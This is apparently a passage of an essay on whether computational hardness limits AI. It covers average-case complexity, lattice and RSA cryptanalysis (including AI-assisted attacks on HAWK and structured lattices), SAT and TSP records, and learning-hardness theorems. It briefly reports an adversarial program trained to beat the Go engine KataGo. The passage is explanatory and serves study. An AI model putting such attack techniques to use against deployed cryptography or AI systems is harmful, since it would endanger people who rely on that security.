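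His proof uses time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the input within t steps. Raising the time limit can shorten this program by at most about n bits in total. The limit can be raised to a fixed power of itself about log n times before it reaches 2^(n/log n), so at least one of these increases shortens the program by no more than about n/log n bits. If the hierarchy is easy on average, the time needed to decide an input is exponential only in this reduction in length.

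For an input of a million bits, n/log n is about 50,000, so ignoring constants the bound falls from 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. Goldberg and colleagues show what reaching polynomial time would take, using two related tasks. The easier task is to tell strings that have a short program with time limit t from strings that have none even with time limit t². The harder task lowers the second limit to t + n², which makes the two kinds of string more alike. For n = 100 and t = 1,000,000, the second limit is 10¹² in the easier task and 1,010,000 in the harder one. In outline, average-case ease implies worst-case ease for the hierarchy exactly when a fast algorithm for the easier task always yields one for the harder task. Goldberg and colleagues also prove that no argument that remains valid with every oracle can establish that implication.

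### Random lattices

Miklós Ajtai found an exception in 1996. His random instances are lists of vectors whose entries are whole numbers modulo q. The task is to find a combination with small coefficients, not all zero, that adds up to zero modulo q. For example, (1, 3), (2, 5) and (4, 6) add up to (7, 14), which is zero modulo 7. Nobody knows a fast method when the vectors have hundreds of entries. Ajtai proved that an algorithm for these random instances could also be used to find vectors in every lattice that are within a polynomial factor of the shortest possible length.

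The reduction starts from any lattice, which divides space into identical cells, and draws many short random vectors. If these are long enough compared with the cells, their positions within the cells are almost uniformly random, whatever the lattice. We round each position to a finer grid that divides the cell q times in every direction, which gives a random vector modulo q. If the algorithm finds a combination of these vectors with small coefficients that sums to zero modulo q, the same combination of the original short vectors, corrected for rounding, is a lattice vector. It is short because the vectors, the corrections and the coefficients are all small. Repeating the procedure gives shorter and shorter lattice vectors, down to a limit.

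Later authors reduced the factor to about n, the number of dimensions, but the approximation problem is probably not NP-hard for factors of √n or more. Random lattice problems are therefore as hard as a worst-case problem that is probably not NP-hard, so Ajtai's theorem doesn't conflict with Bogdanov and Trevisan's.

Deployed encryption mostly uses structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes the encryption more efficient. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an unreleased Claude model, for some problems on such lattices. According to Aaronson, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), the algorithm runs in time n^(O(log n)) for lattices of fixed rank, where n is the degree of the algebraic structure, but its running time grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about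 Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the standards use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024, which are far too small for the method to help.

Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports an estimate by a review group of outside cryptographers that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not break the smallest versions of two of the standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones. The worst-case guarantee for structured schemes only links the hardness of random instances to that of the hardest lattices with the same structure, so it offers no protection if even those are easy.

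### When a slightly better guess is a break

Cryptography provides the strongest practical case of problems that are hard on the instances people use. Its basic object is a one-way function, which a fast program can compute but no fast program can reverse. More precisely, if we choose an input x at random and reveal only f(x), every polynomial-time algorithm has a negligible probability of finding an input with the same output. A probability is negligible if, for every constant c, it eventually falls below 1/n^c as the input length n grows. The best-known candidate is multiplying two large random primes.

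A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no fast test can distinguish from truly random bits with more than negligible advantage. If a fast program is given the first 100 bits of the output and predicts the next one correctly 51% of the time, it will be right about 51,000 times over 100,000 different seeds. With truly random bits it would be right about 50,000 times, and the chance of more than 50,500 correct predictions would be less than one in a thousand. Counting the correct predictions therefore distinguishes the generator's output from random bits. Andrew Yao proved the converse, that if a fast test can distinguish the output from random bits, a fast program can predict some bit from the preceding bits with a noticeable advantage over chance.

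The approximation condition is therefore met in an extreme form. A route 5% longer than the best is still useful, but if the generator is secure, no fast algorithm can predict the next bit with even 51% accuracy. Johan Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby proved that any one-way function can be used to build a pseudorandom generator, so this kind of hardness exists in both Minicrypt and Cryptomania. The same tools produce patterns that no fast machine learning algorithm can learn from examples.

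### Current factoring records and attacks

No theorem shows that factoring is hard, and it is probably not NP-hard, since both yes and no answers to its decision version have short proofs that can be checked quickly. The evidence that it is hard is mainly that decades of attempts to find a fast method have failed, and that record factorizations have taken roughly as much computation as predicted.

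UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge* reports that in 2020 a French and American team factored RSA-250, a 250-digit challenge number, using 2,700 years of processor-core time. Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that he used the established method, the number field sieve, and that the computation took about 4,900 GPU-days and cost an estimated $414,000. AI agents helped write and tune the code. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People* (2026) reports that Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored the larger RSA-896 the same month with help from Claude.

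RSA keys in use today have at least 2,048 bits. *New RSA number factored* estimates that breaking one would take about 10¹⁰ times as much work as factoring RSA-260. At Lu's cost per unit of work, that comes to about $4 quadrillion. A large enough quantum computer could break such a key in polynomial time, but none exists yet.

In September 2026, researchers from UC San Diego and the French institute Inria described a way to forge RSA signatures without factoring the modulus or recovering the key. The attacker needs temporary access to a service that applies the private key to any number it receives. For 1,024-bit keys, the attack took about 1,380 core-years, against an estimated 500,000 to 1,000,000 for factoring, according to Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026). For 2,048-bit keys, Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack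 textbook RSA cryptography* gives 2⁹⁰ operations instead of 2¹¹². The usual signature formats do not provide the access the attack needs.

*Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that in November, AI agents at Google DeepMind made a 1,024-bit attack 1,600 times as efficient. The attack requires control of about half of the data block being signed. When an attacker factors many 1,024-bit keys at once, the agents' work also cuts the average resources needed for each additional key by a factor of 30.

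HAWK, a proposed signature scheme based on structured lattices, fared worse. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that Claude Mythos Preview had helped to find. The attack uses a symmetry of the lattice, and The Hacker News (2026) puts the expected time to recover a key for the smallest version at 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. According to Wetmore's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026), the designers then withdrew the scheme from the US standardisation process.

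None of these attacks shows that one-way functions don't exist. They do show that a limit on AI is less secure if it is based on a particular scheme than if it is based on the existence of some one-way function, because structure that makes a scheme efficient can also help an attacker. Following the same logic, the review group recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

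### Hidden cliques

Random instances can also be hard, even when nobody designed them for secrecy. Suppose that among a million people each pair knows each other with probability 1/2. For large n, the largest group who all know each other has about 2 log₂ n members. The formula gives 40 for a million people, though the exact calculation gives 33. A simple program can find a group of about 20 by repeatedly adding someone who knows everyone chosen so far, since each choice halves the number of candidates. This is typically within a factor of 2 of the best, whereas Zuckerman's theorem excludes a factor of n^(1−ε) in the worst case. But nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that typically finds a group larger by any fixed percentage as n grows.

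In the planted clique problem, someone picks k of the people at random and introduces them all to each other. The task is to find this group.

- With k = 10,000, we only have to count acquaintances. An average person has 500,000, with a standard deviation of 500, while members of the group have about 505,000.
- With k = 1,000, which is √n, membership adds only about one standard deviation, so counting fails. Noga Alon, Michael Krivelevich and Benny Sudakov showed in 1998 that the eigenvectors of the table of links still reveal groups of this order of size.
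- With k = 100, the group is far too large to have arisen by chance, but no known polynomial-time method finds groups of such a size as n grows. Checking every set of 40 people would reveal it, but there are about 10¹⁹² such sets.

A hidden group is therefore detectable in principle once k is somewhat above 2 log n, but the known fast algorithms need k around √n. No one has proved from P ≠ NP that detection is hard between these sizes. The evidence that it is hard is that families of algorithms, including powerful versions of semidefinite programming, provably fail in this range.

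### Random 3-SAT

Random 3-SAT shows a similar pattern. We choose each clause at random, and the difficulty depends on the number of clauses per variable. Calculations from statistical physics indicate that formulas change from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable at about 4.27 clauses per variable. With 1,000 variables and 3,000 clauses, simple programs usually find a satisfying assignment quickly. Finding one becomes much harder close to 4,270 clauses.

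A random 3-SAT formula with 1,000 variables and 10,000 clauses has an expected 2⁻⁹²⁶ or so satisfying assignments, so it almost certainly has none. But the known polynomial-time methods for proving this about a given formula need about n^1.5 clauses for n variables, or roughly 31,600 for 1,000 variables if we ignore constants. In 2002 Uriel Feige assumed that no fast method can prove it with a constant number of clauses per variable, and he derived approximation limits that nobody had been able to derive from P ≠ NP.

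### Low-degree predictions

Theorists often predict where such problems become hard by testing how well simple statistics distinguish a purely random network from one with a hidden structure. These statistics are polynomials in the variables that record which links are present. The number of links has degree 1, and the number of triangles has degree 3. A polynomial's advantage is the difference between its average values in the two cases, divided by its standard deviation in the random case.

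For the planted clique, even counting the links gives the right threshold, which is about √n. A group of k people adds about k²/4 links, and the standard deviation of the total number of links is about n/2.83, so the advantage is about 0.7k²/n. With a million people, the advantage is 0.007 for k = 100, 0.7 for k = 1,000 and 70 for k = 10,000. Polynomials of somewhat higher degree don't lower the threshold noticeably.

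In 2018 Samuel Hopkins turned this method into the low-degree conjecture. It predicts that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell the two cases apart if, for some c > 0, no polynomial of degree up to (log n)^(1+c) has more than a bounded advantage. The conjecture requires a hidden structure that doesn't depend on how we number the points, and some random noise in the links. The noise is there to defeat methods such as Gaussian elimination, which can exploit exact algebraic relations.

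A stronger form of the low-degree conjecture also predicts longer running times when higher-degree polynomials fail. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) refutes this form with a network in which all polynomials of degree up to some fixed power of n have zero advantage. The conjecture would imply a running time nearly exponential in that power of n, but the paper's algorithm needs only n^(O(log n)) steps.

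This left the polynomial-time form open until *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refuted it too. In Mao's network, each point has a hidden vector, and an algebraic rule applied to the vectors of two points determines whether they are linked. Any small set of links looks like independent coin tosses. To detect the rule, the algorithm takes √n points, records each one's links to a small set of other points, and extends each record with products of its entries. The extended records are almost always linearly independent in a random network, but not in Mao's, where they come from a small family of polynomials. Gaussian elimination can detect this dependence despite slight noise, because enough records remain intact. The whole test takes about n² steps.

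Both counterexamples contain algebraic structure that, as far as anyone knows, the planted clique problem lacks, so the prediction for cliques may well be right. But we can no longer infer that every fast algorithm fails just because low-degree polynomials do. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that algorithms can detect despite noise, but finding a natural condition that does so is still an open problem.

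### Who chooses the inputs

Whether an AI system will meet hard instances depends on who or what chooses them. Quicksort, for example, takes roughly 20 million steps to sort a million items in a typical order, but an attacker who knows the program can submit a list that forces about a trillion. *Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions denial-of-service attacks of this kind. Choosing the comparison items at random defends against them, because no list is then reliably slow.

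Randomisation doesn't make every problem easy. If one-way functions exist, an adversary can produce instances that no fast program can solve, and cryptographic software does this whenever it generates a key. An AI system trying to read an encrypted message therefore faces inputs that experts chose for their difficulty, after discarding schemes like HAWK that turned out to be too easy to break.

Instances that arise in nature and commerce usually aren't chosen to be hard. Customers, for example, choose where to live without considering how difficult the resulting delivery routes will be to optimize, and programs have found provably optimal travelling salesman tours of up to 85,900 places. Industrial SAT instances are also often far easier than random formulas of the same size. Ordinary inputs can still be hard, however. A company that packs its schedule until only a few solutions remain may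 be moving its scheduling problem towards the hard region, much as adding clauses can do to a random 3-SAT formula. The company can find out whether its inputs are hard only by testing algorithms on them.

An adversary may also control only part of the input, whereas the owner of an encryption key controls the whole instance. Suppose a competitor places five fake orders to disrupt a day's deliveries to 995 real customers. The van can follow a good route for the real customers and make a separate detour to each fake address. If every fake address is within 2 km of a real stop, the detours add at most 20 km, however cleverly the competitor chose the addresses.

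## Hard problems at real sizes

For 3-SAT formulas small enough for a computer to store, the best proven running times are close to 1.307ⁿ steps, where n is the number of variables. Jiang and Cai (2026) prove such a bound in *A Better Analysis For PPSZ For 3-SAT* for PPSZ, a simple randomised algorithm that goes through the variables in random order. If a few clauses already determine a variable's value, PPSZ uses that value. Otherwise, it picks one at random.

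On a formula with exactly one satisfying assignment, PPSZ has to guess about 38.6% of the variables in the worst case. With 100 variables, a run succeeds only if about 38.6 coin tosses all come out right, so we expect to need about 2 to the power 38.6 runs, which is 1.307¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹¹.

### From a formula to a running time

The table shows how 1.307ⁿ grows and how long that many steps take at a billion steps per second.

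| Variables | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 × 10⁵ | under a millisecond |
| 100 | 4 × 10¹¹ | 7 minutes |
| 150 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 9 years |
| 200 | 2 × 10²³ | 6 million years |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10¹¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁹⁹ years |

If an algorithm takes cⁿ steps on n variables, multiplying the computing power by k lets it handle log k/log c more variables in the same time. For c = 1.307, twice the power adds 2.6 variables and a thousand times the power adds 26. If one computer can handle 142 variables in a year, a thousand such computers could handle only 168.

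These figures are upper bounds on the running time of one algorithm, PPSZ. They don't prove that a formula with 1,000 variables needs 10¹¹⁶ steps, and no known theorem gives a lower bound close to that. They also leave out factors polynomial in n, which can be large. PPSZ checks small sets of clauses at every variable, and 4,000 clauses contain about 10¹⁰ sets of three.

The base has barely changed since 2011, when *3-SAT Faster and Simpler* gave 1.308. Jiang and Cai lowered the bound for 1,000 variables by about 0.001% compared with the previous analysis of PPSZ. They changed only the analysis, so the algorithm runs no faster.

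A different algorithm can change the prediction far more. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a claim in the Washington Post that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. Checking all 2.6 × 10¹⁹ possible tours at a billion per second would take about 800 years. But a method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 stores the shortest path through every subset of the cities, for each possible last city. It takes about n² × 2ⁿ steps, which for 22 cities is about two billion, or two seconds at a billion steps per second.

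### Why solvers handle millions of variables

For a million variables, 1.307ⁿ has more than 116,000 digits. Yet modern SAT solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables and clauses, according to *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), and formulas from real-world problems tend to take much less time than average ones.

One reason is that a formula can have far more variables than independent choices. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether two designs for a chip with 200 inputs ever produce different outputs. The formula has a variable for every gate, perhaps a million, but once the 200 inputs have values, the clauses determine all the other variables. This leaves 2²⁰⁰ cases, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, which is still far too many to try.

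Clause learning reduces the number further. A solver guesses a value for one variable, works out everything that follows, and guesses again until it finds a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, the solver works out which guesses caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination.

For example, suppose a formula contains these four clauses among many others:

- not x, or not y, or z
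- not x, or not y, or not z
- not x, or y, or w
- not x, or y, or not w

The solver guesses that x is true, then guesses 20 unrelated variables, and then guesses that y is true. The first clause now requires z to be true and the second requires it to be false. If y is false, w must likewise be both true and false. So x can't be true, but a solver that only backtracks may try all 2²⁰ (about a million) settings of the unrelated variables before it changes x. A solver with clause learning records "not x, or not y" after the first contradiction and "not x" after the second, then goes straight back to x.

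Learning works well when contradictions have short explanations like this one. In formulas that describe chips, programs or timetables, many parts interact with only a few others, so a contradiction often involves few guesses. Theorists do not fully understand which formulas are easy for this reason.

The solver developer Armin Biere measured the progress by running old solvers on modern machines. A solver from 1997 solved 7 of the formulas from the 2022 SAT Competition, one from 2008 solved 190, and one from 2021 solved 284. The hardware was the same, so the difference comes from the algorithms.

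Clause learning fails on some small formulas despite their obvious structure. One such formula, with only 420 variables, encodes the claim that 21 parcels fit into 20 lockers with at most one parcel per locker. Clause learning is a form of resolution, which combines two clauses into a new one. For example, "not x, or not y" and "not x, or y" combine into "not x". Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the number of resolution steps needed to show that such parcel formulas are unsatisfiable grows exponentially with the number of parcels. This bound applies to clause learning, but not to a solver that also detects that the parcels are interchangeable and considers only one order of them.

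### SAT competitions and AI-improved solvers

In the main track of the yearly SAT Competition, solvers have 5,000 seconds for each formula. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 of 400 formulas and the runner-up 321. The winning team used language models to improve an existing solver.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, let AI agents rewrite entire solvers. The agents started from five 2024 solvers and made 70 rounds of changes, with only the 2024 formulas as feedback. On the 2025 formulas, the three best new solvers solved 347, 345 and 344, while the official winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 334 in the same tests. The developers ran these tests themselves, on different hardware from the competition's. The gain of 13 formulas over the winner is real progress,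 but small compared with the gains over decades that Biere measured.

According to the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, the organisers created separate sub-tracks for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in 2026 and excluded them from the regular prizes. The regular winner solved 276 formulas, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026). It combined the solver Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that exploits symmetries like the one between the parcels.

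SAtRes, a research group in Karlsruhe, also entered a parallel solver. It solved 300 formulas with 32 processor cores and 1,000 seconds per formula, and 301 with 800 cores and 200 seconds. If both tracks used the same formulas, the solver solved one more with five times as much processor time.

The SAT Competition tests solvers near the limit of what they can do, so the share of formulas solved doesn't show how often solvers succeed on everyday problems. Each team in the main track must submit 20 new formulas, at least ten of which must be neither too easy for an old solver nor too hard for the team's own. The limit therefore moves each year.

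### Tours solved exactly

The largest travelling salesman instance for which a tour has been proved shortest has 85,900 points, taken from a computer chip design. A team solved it in 2006. Earlier records on the University of Waterloo's list grew from 318 cities in 1980 to 24,978 in 2004. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) reports that the computation used more than 136 years of processor time and that checking the finished proof took 569 hours.

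The proof avoids listing tours by starting from a simpler problem, in which the salesman may use a fraction of a link as long as the fractions at each city add up to two. Every real tour satisfies this rule, so the shortest solution of the simpler problem can't be longer than the shortest tour. Linear programming finds this solution quickly, but it may consist of several separate loops. The program then adds another rule that every tour satisfies, for example that at least two links must leave a given group of cities. Each such rule, called a cutting plane, can raise the lower bound on the length of the shortest tour. When new rules stop helping, the program picks a link and considers the tours that use it and those that don't separately.

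A good lower bound also rules out links that would make a tour too long to be optimal. In the 85,900-city instance, this left 265,259 of 3.7 billion possible links, or about three per city.

Between December 2024 and March 2025, William Cook, Keld Helsgaun and two colleagues used the same approach to find the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. This is the largest instance solved so far that uses travel times on a road map. The university's *korea81998 Computation* compares the computation needed for this tour with that needed for four earlier ones.

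| Stops | Year solved | Cases in the search | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 years |
| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 years |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 years |
| 40,426 Japanese shops | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 years |
| 81,998 Korean bars | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 years |

The Korean tour has the most stops but took less than a fifth of the processor time that the US sites needed, partly because the researchers spent longer finding cutting planes. They also ask whether they were lucky with this instance, but they can't test this because each attempt takes so long. The Held–Karp method would need more than 10²⁴⁶⁹³ steps for the Korean tour.

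Within an hour of receiving the data, Helsgaun found a tour 0.09% longer than the shortest, and found the shortest one the next day. The other three months went mainly into proving that no tour is shorter.

No one has proved that the best known tour of 1,904,711 places around the world is the shortest possible. Yuichi Nagata found this tour on 17 October 2025, and the University of Waterloo's *World TSP* gives its length as 7,515,755,912 metres. It is 44 metres shorter than the 2021 record and at most 0.0471% longer than an optimal tour. The lower bound used to calculate that percentage dates from 2007, so the tour may be closer to optimal than the percentage suggests.

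Some much smaller instances are still hard. The University of Waterloo's *XIA16928* lists a chip instance from 2002 as open. The instance has 16,928 points, about a fifth as many as the Korean instance. Its best known tour has length 52,850, and the lower bound is 52,838.

A change in the task can matter even more. A delivery company with several vans has to divide the customers among them without overloading any van. The CVRPLib benchmark includes a set of 100 such problems with at most 1,000 customers each, and researchers have found provably optimal solutions to only 61. Most of the best known solutions to the other 39 are probably optimal too, because nobody has improved any of them since June 2021.

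### Chess and Go

Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n × n board is EXPTIME-complete, and J. M. Robson proved the same for Go two years later, so neither game has a polynomial-time algorithm.

Both proofs depend on rules that allow games to last exponentially many moves. In ordinary chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. If n × n chess has a similar limit that grows only polynomially with n, every game has polynomial length. A program can then examine all continuations one at a time in polynomial memory, which puts the problem in PSPACE. Robson's proof assumes the basic ko rule, which forbids a player to recapture immediately if that would restore the previous position. It doesn't cover rules that forbid repeating any earlier position.

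For boards of the usual size, we have to look at the number of positions. Checkers on an n × n board is also EXPTIME-complete, but the 8 × 8 game has only about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Chess has roughly 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and a program visiting 10¹⁸ per second would need more than 10¹⁸ years to visit them all. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions on the usual 19 × 19 board.

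Perfect play in chess and Go is therefore probably beyond any known method, but programs have played better than the best humans for years. To win, a program only has to make better moves than its opponent. The complexity researcher lazygraduatestudent argues on a forum that even a superintelligence couldn't always work out who wins from a random Go position, but adds that humans can't either, so an AI could still beat them every time.

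The best programs do make serious mistakes. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit the Go program KataGo, and it won most of its games by making KataGo lose large groups of stones. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, used the same strategy to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program in 2023.

The technologist Nathan Myhrvold argued that mathematicians need not fear for their jobs, because some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers. He also named chess and Go as AI's most impressive successes. *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that these games are hard in exactly the sense his argument requires.

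### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Ramez Naam used some cases of protein folding as an example of an exponentially difficult problem. The usual theorems concern a simplified model, in which the chain has two kinds of bead, one of which repels water, and lies on a grid without crossing itself. The task is to place as many pairs of water-repelling beads as possible next to each other. In 1998, two groups proved that this is NP-hard, one for two-dimensional grids and the other for three-dimensional ones.

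If each of the 99 links in a protein of 100 amino acids can take three positions, the protein has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Many natural proteins fold within seconds or less, so they can't be trying every shape. Evolution has favoured chains that fold reliably, because a protein stuck in the wrong shape is usually useless to the cell, so natural proteins are a special selection of instances of the folding problem.

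DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 used this in 2020. It learned from known structures and from related proteins in other species, and for many natural proteins it predicts the shape to within about the width of an atom. It doesn't solve the grid problem, which requires finding the best fold of every possible chain. Its predictions are less reliable for proteins without known relatives, and some proteins have no single stable shape.

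### Random formulas near the threshold

In 1997 Bart Selman, Henry Kautz and David McAllester challenged their colleagues to prove that a random 3-SAT formula with 700 variables, near the threshold of about 4.27 clauses per variable, is unsatisfiable. Olivier Dubois and Gilles Dequen did so in 2001 with a computation that took about a month.

A month at a billion steps per second is 2.6 × 10¹⁵ steps, so even here the worst-case bound of 1.307⁷⁰⁰, or about 10⁸¹, greatly overestimates the number of steps. Fitting a curve of the form cⁿ to this one result gives c of about 1.052. On that curve, a formula with 10,000 variables would take 10²²⁰ steps, yet solvers routinely handle industrial formulas of that size.

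Clause learning helps little because a random formula has no small group of clauses that contradict each other. A contradiction depends on many guesses at once, so the solver learns long clauses that exclude few cases. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that resolution almost always needs exponentially many steps to show that such a formula is unsatisfiable. The theorem doesn't depend on whether P equals NP, and it applies to clause learning as solvers use it. It doesn't rule out that other methods could be faster.

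Satisfiable random formulas are easier. In 2002 physicists introduced survey propagation, an algorithm that finds satisfying assignments for formulas with a million variables and about 4.2 clauses per variable.

### Forecasts of chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. A simple example is a number x between 0 and 1 that we repeatedly replace with 4x(1 − x). On average, each step doubles any error in x. If we know the starting value to within a millionth, we can predict about 20 steps, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

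Predicting 100 steps takes only 300 arithmetic operations on numbers with 30 or 40 digits, but we would need to measure the starting value to about 30 digits. No instrument can do this, so the limit here comes from measurement and would remain even if P equalled NP.

Weather forecasts face both limits. If errors double every two days, halving the error in the initial measurements extends the forecast by two days, and measuring a thousand times as accurately extends it by about 20. Real gains are smaller because errors in small air movements grow faster than errors in large ones. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could limit detailed forecasts to about two weeks, however good the measurements are.

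Computing power also limits weather forecasts. Making a weather model's grid twice as fine in all three dimensions produces eight times as many cells, and the time steps usually have to be half as long, so the work increases sixteenfold. A thousand times the computing power therefore makes the grid less than six times as fine. The work grows polynomially with the fineness of the grid, and new methods can reduce it. In 2023, for example, Google DeepMind's GraphCast produced ten-day forecasts in about a minute. But faster computation can't recover details of today's weather that nobody measured.

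The researcher lazygraduatestudent suggests that AI may never predict chaotic systems accurately. That is plausible for a system's exact state far in the future, but a less exact forecast may still be possible. After 1,000 steps of the example, we can't say what x is, but we know it is below 1/2 in about half of all cases.

### Comparing the prediction with measurements

Anyone who uses an asymptotic bound to argue that AI can't do a task should calculate how many steps it predicts at the task's actual size, then compare that with what existing programs achieve. For the delivery company's 1,000 addresses and one van, the Held–Karp method would take about 10³⁰⁷ steps. But Cook reports that Concorde, the program behind the exact records, can use its default settings to find a provably shortest tour of 2,141 stops in Daejeon, Korea. The bound therefore doesn't show that AI can't plan the company's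 route.

The comparison gives a different result if the company has many vans with limited capacity, because researchers still lack proofs of optimality for many instances with at most 1,000 customers. There is therefore evidence that provably best plans are hard to get, but not that good plans are.

The company can also measure how its solver's running time grows on its own orders. Suppose the solver typically takes 10 seconds for 200 customers and 100 seconds for 220. If the time keeps rising tenfold for every 20 customers, 300 customers will take a million seconds, or nearly 12 days, and a computer a thousand times as fast would handle only 60 more customers in the same time. The company should test many lists of each size, since lists of the same length can differ enormously in difficulty. It should also repeat the measurement when a better solver appears, because the growth rate depends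 on both the solver and the problem.

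## Hardness of learning and the claimed proof against human-level AI

A route solver needs an exact description of its problem. For many tasks, nobody can write such a description, so programmers have a program learn from examples. Learning has its own hardness theorems. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) use one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* to argue that building human-level AI by machine learning is infeasible in practice. They state the claim formally and give a proof, so we can check what the theorem covers.

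### Valiant's model of learning

Suppose the delivery company wants to predict which orders will arrive late. It describes each order with 100 yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is raining, and it knows which past orders were late. In Leslie Valiant's 1984 model, an unknown rule from a known class determines the answer, and the examples come from an unknown probability distribution. The learner outputs a hypothesis, a program that makes predictions. We might require that, with probability at least 95%, the hypothesis is wrong on at most 5% of new orders from the same distribution.

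A class of rules is learnable if one algorithm can meet any such requirement for every rule in the class and every distribution. The algorithm's running time must be polynomial in the number of facts, the size of the rule, and the inverses of the permitted error and failure probability. Theorists call this PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct".

The number of examples is rarely the obstacle to learning. Suppose some program of at most 10,000 bits predicts late orders perfectly. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰¹ programs that short, and each one that is wrong on more than 5% of orders fits m random examples with probability at most 0.95^m. With 140,000 examples, the chance that any of these inaccurate programs fits them all is far below 5%. The company can therefore be almost certain that any program that short which fits the data is wrong on at most 5% of orders, but there are too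 many programs to find one by trying them all.

### Rules of a fixed form

Some theorems show that it is hard to find a hypothesis of a particular form. For example, a rule might contain three lists of facts and predict "late" if every fact on at least one list holds. Leonard Pitt and Valiant proved in 1988 that no fast algorithm can learn such rules if its hypothesis must have the same form, unless every NP problem has a fast randomised algorithm.

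Their proof turns the problem of colouring a network with three colours into a set of example orders, some late and some punctual. Suppose the network has 100 points and 300 links. Each order is then described by 100 facts, one for each point. Each point gives an example of a late order in which only that point's fact is false. Each link gives an example of a punctual order in which only the facts for its two ends are false.

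If a valid colouring exists, we can list, for each colour, the facts for all points of other colours. The example for a red point then satisfies the red list. The example for a link would satisfy the red list only if both its ends were red, which a valid colouring forbids. Conversely, any rule of this form that fits all 400 examples gives a valid colouring, because each point can take the colour of a list that its example satisfies. A learner that keeps its error below 1/400 on these examples must fit them all, so it would solve the colouring problem.

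The same rules are easy to learn if the learner can express its hypothesis in another form. The rule "A and B, or C and D, or E and F" holds exactly when every condition in a certain set holds, including "A or C or E" and "A or C or F". With 100 facts, there are about 1.3 million possible such conditions. The learner starts with all of them and deletes each one that is false for any late order.

### Rules that are hard in any form

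Michael Kearns and Valiant showed in 1989 that some classes are hard to learn whatever form the learner's hypothesis takes. Suppose each example consists of a random bit encrypted with a public key, together with the bit itself. A small circuit with the secret key built in can decrypt the encrypted bit, so a short rule for finding the bit exists. Encrypting requires only the public key, so an attacker could generate as many training examples as they liked. A learner that then predicted the bit correctly even 51% of the time would break the encryption. If RSA is secure, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all Boolean formulas, all finite automata (machines with a fixed number of internal states) or all neural networks with a certain fixed number of layers.

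Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi extended such results to much smaller neural networks in 2021. They assumed that pseudorandom generators can be secure even when each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits. Under this assumption, learning is hard as soon as the number of hidden units grows with the number of inputs, however slowly. In 2020 they had shown, under a related assumption, that no fast algorithm can learn networks with one hidden layer for most random choices of weights and every distribution of inputs.

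Training often succeeds on networks far larger than these. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which are about whether one algorithm can handle every input distribution, or at least some specially constructed ones.

### Parity and gradient training

Programmers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the average error on the examples. Kearns's statistical-query model describes learners that see the examples only through averages, each of which has a small error.

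Parity shows how restrictive this is. Someone secretly chooses a subset of 100 bits, and the label of each random string is 1 if an odd number of the chosen bits are 1. In each query, the learner proposes a function with values between −1 and 1 and asks how strongly it correlates with the label. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. The squares of one function's correlations with all 2¹⁰⁰ parities therefore add up to at most 1, so at most a million parities can have a correlation above 0.001 with it.

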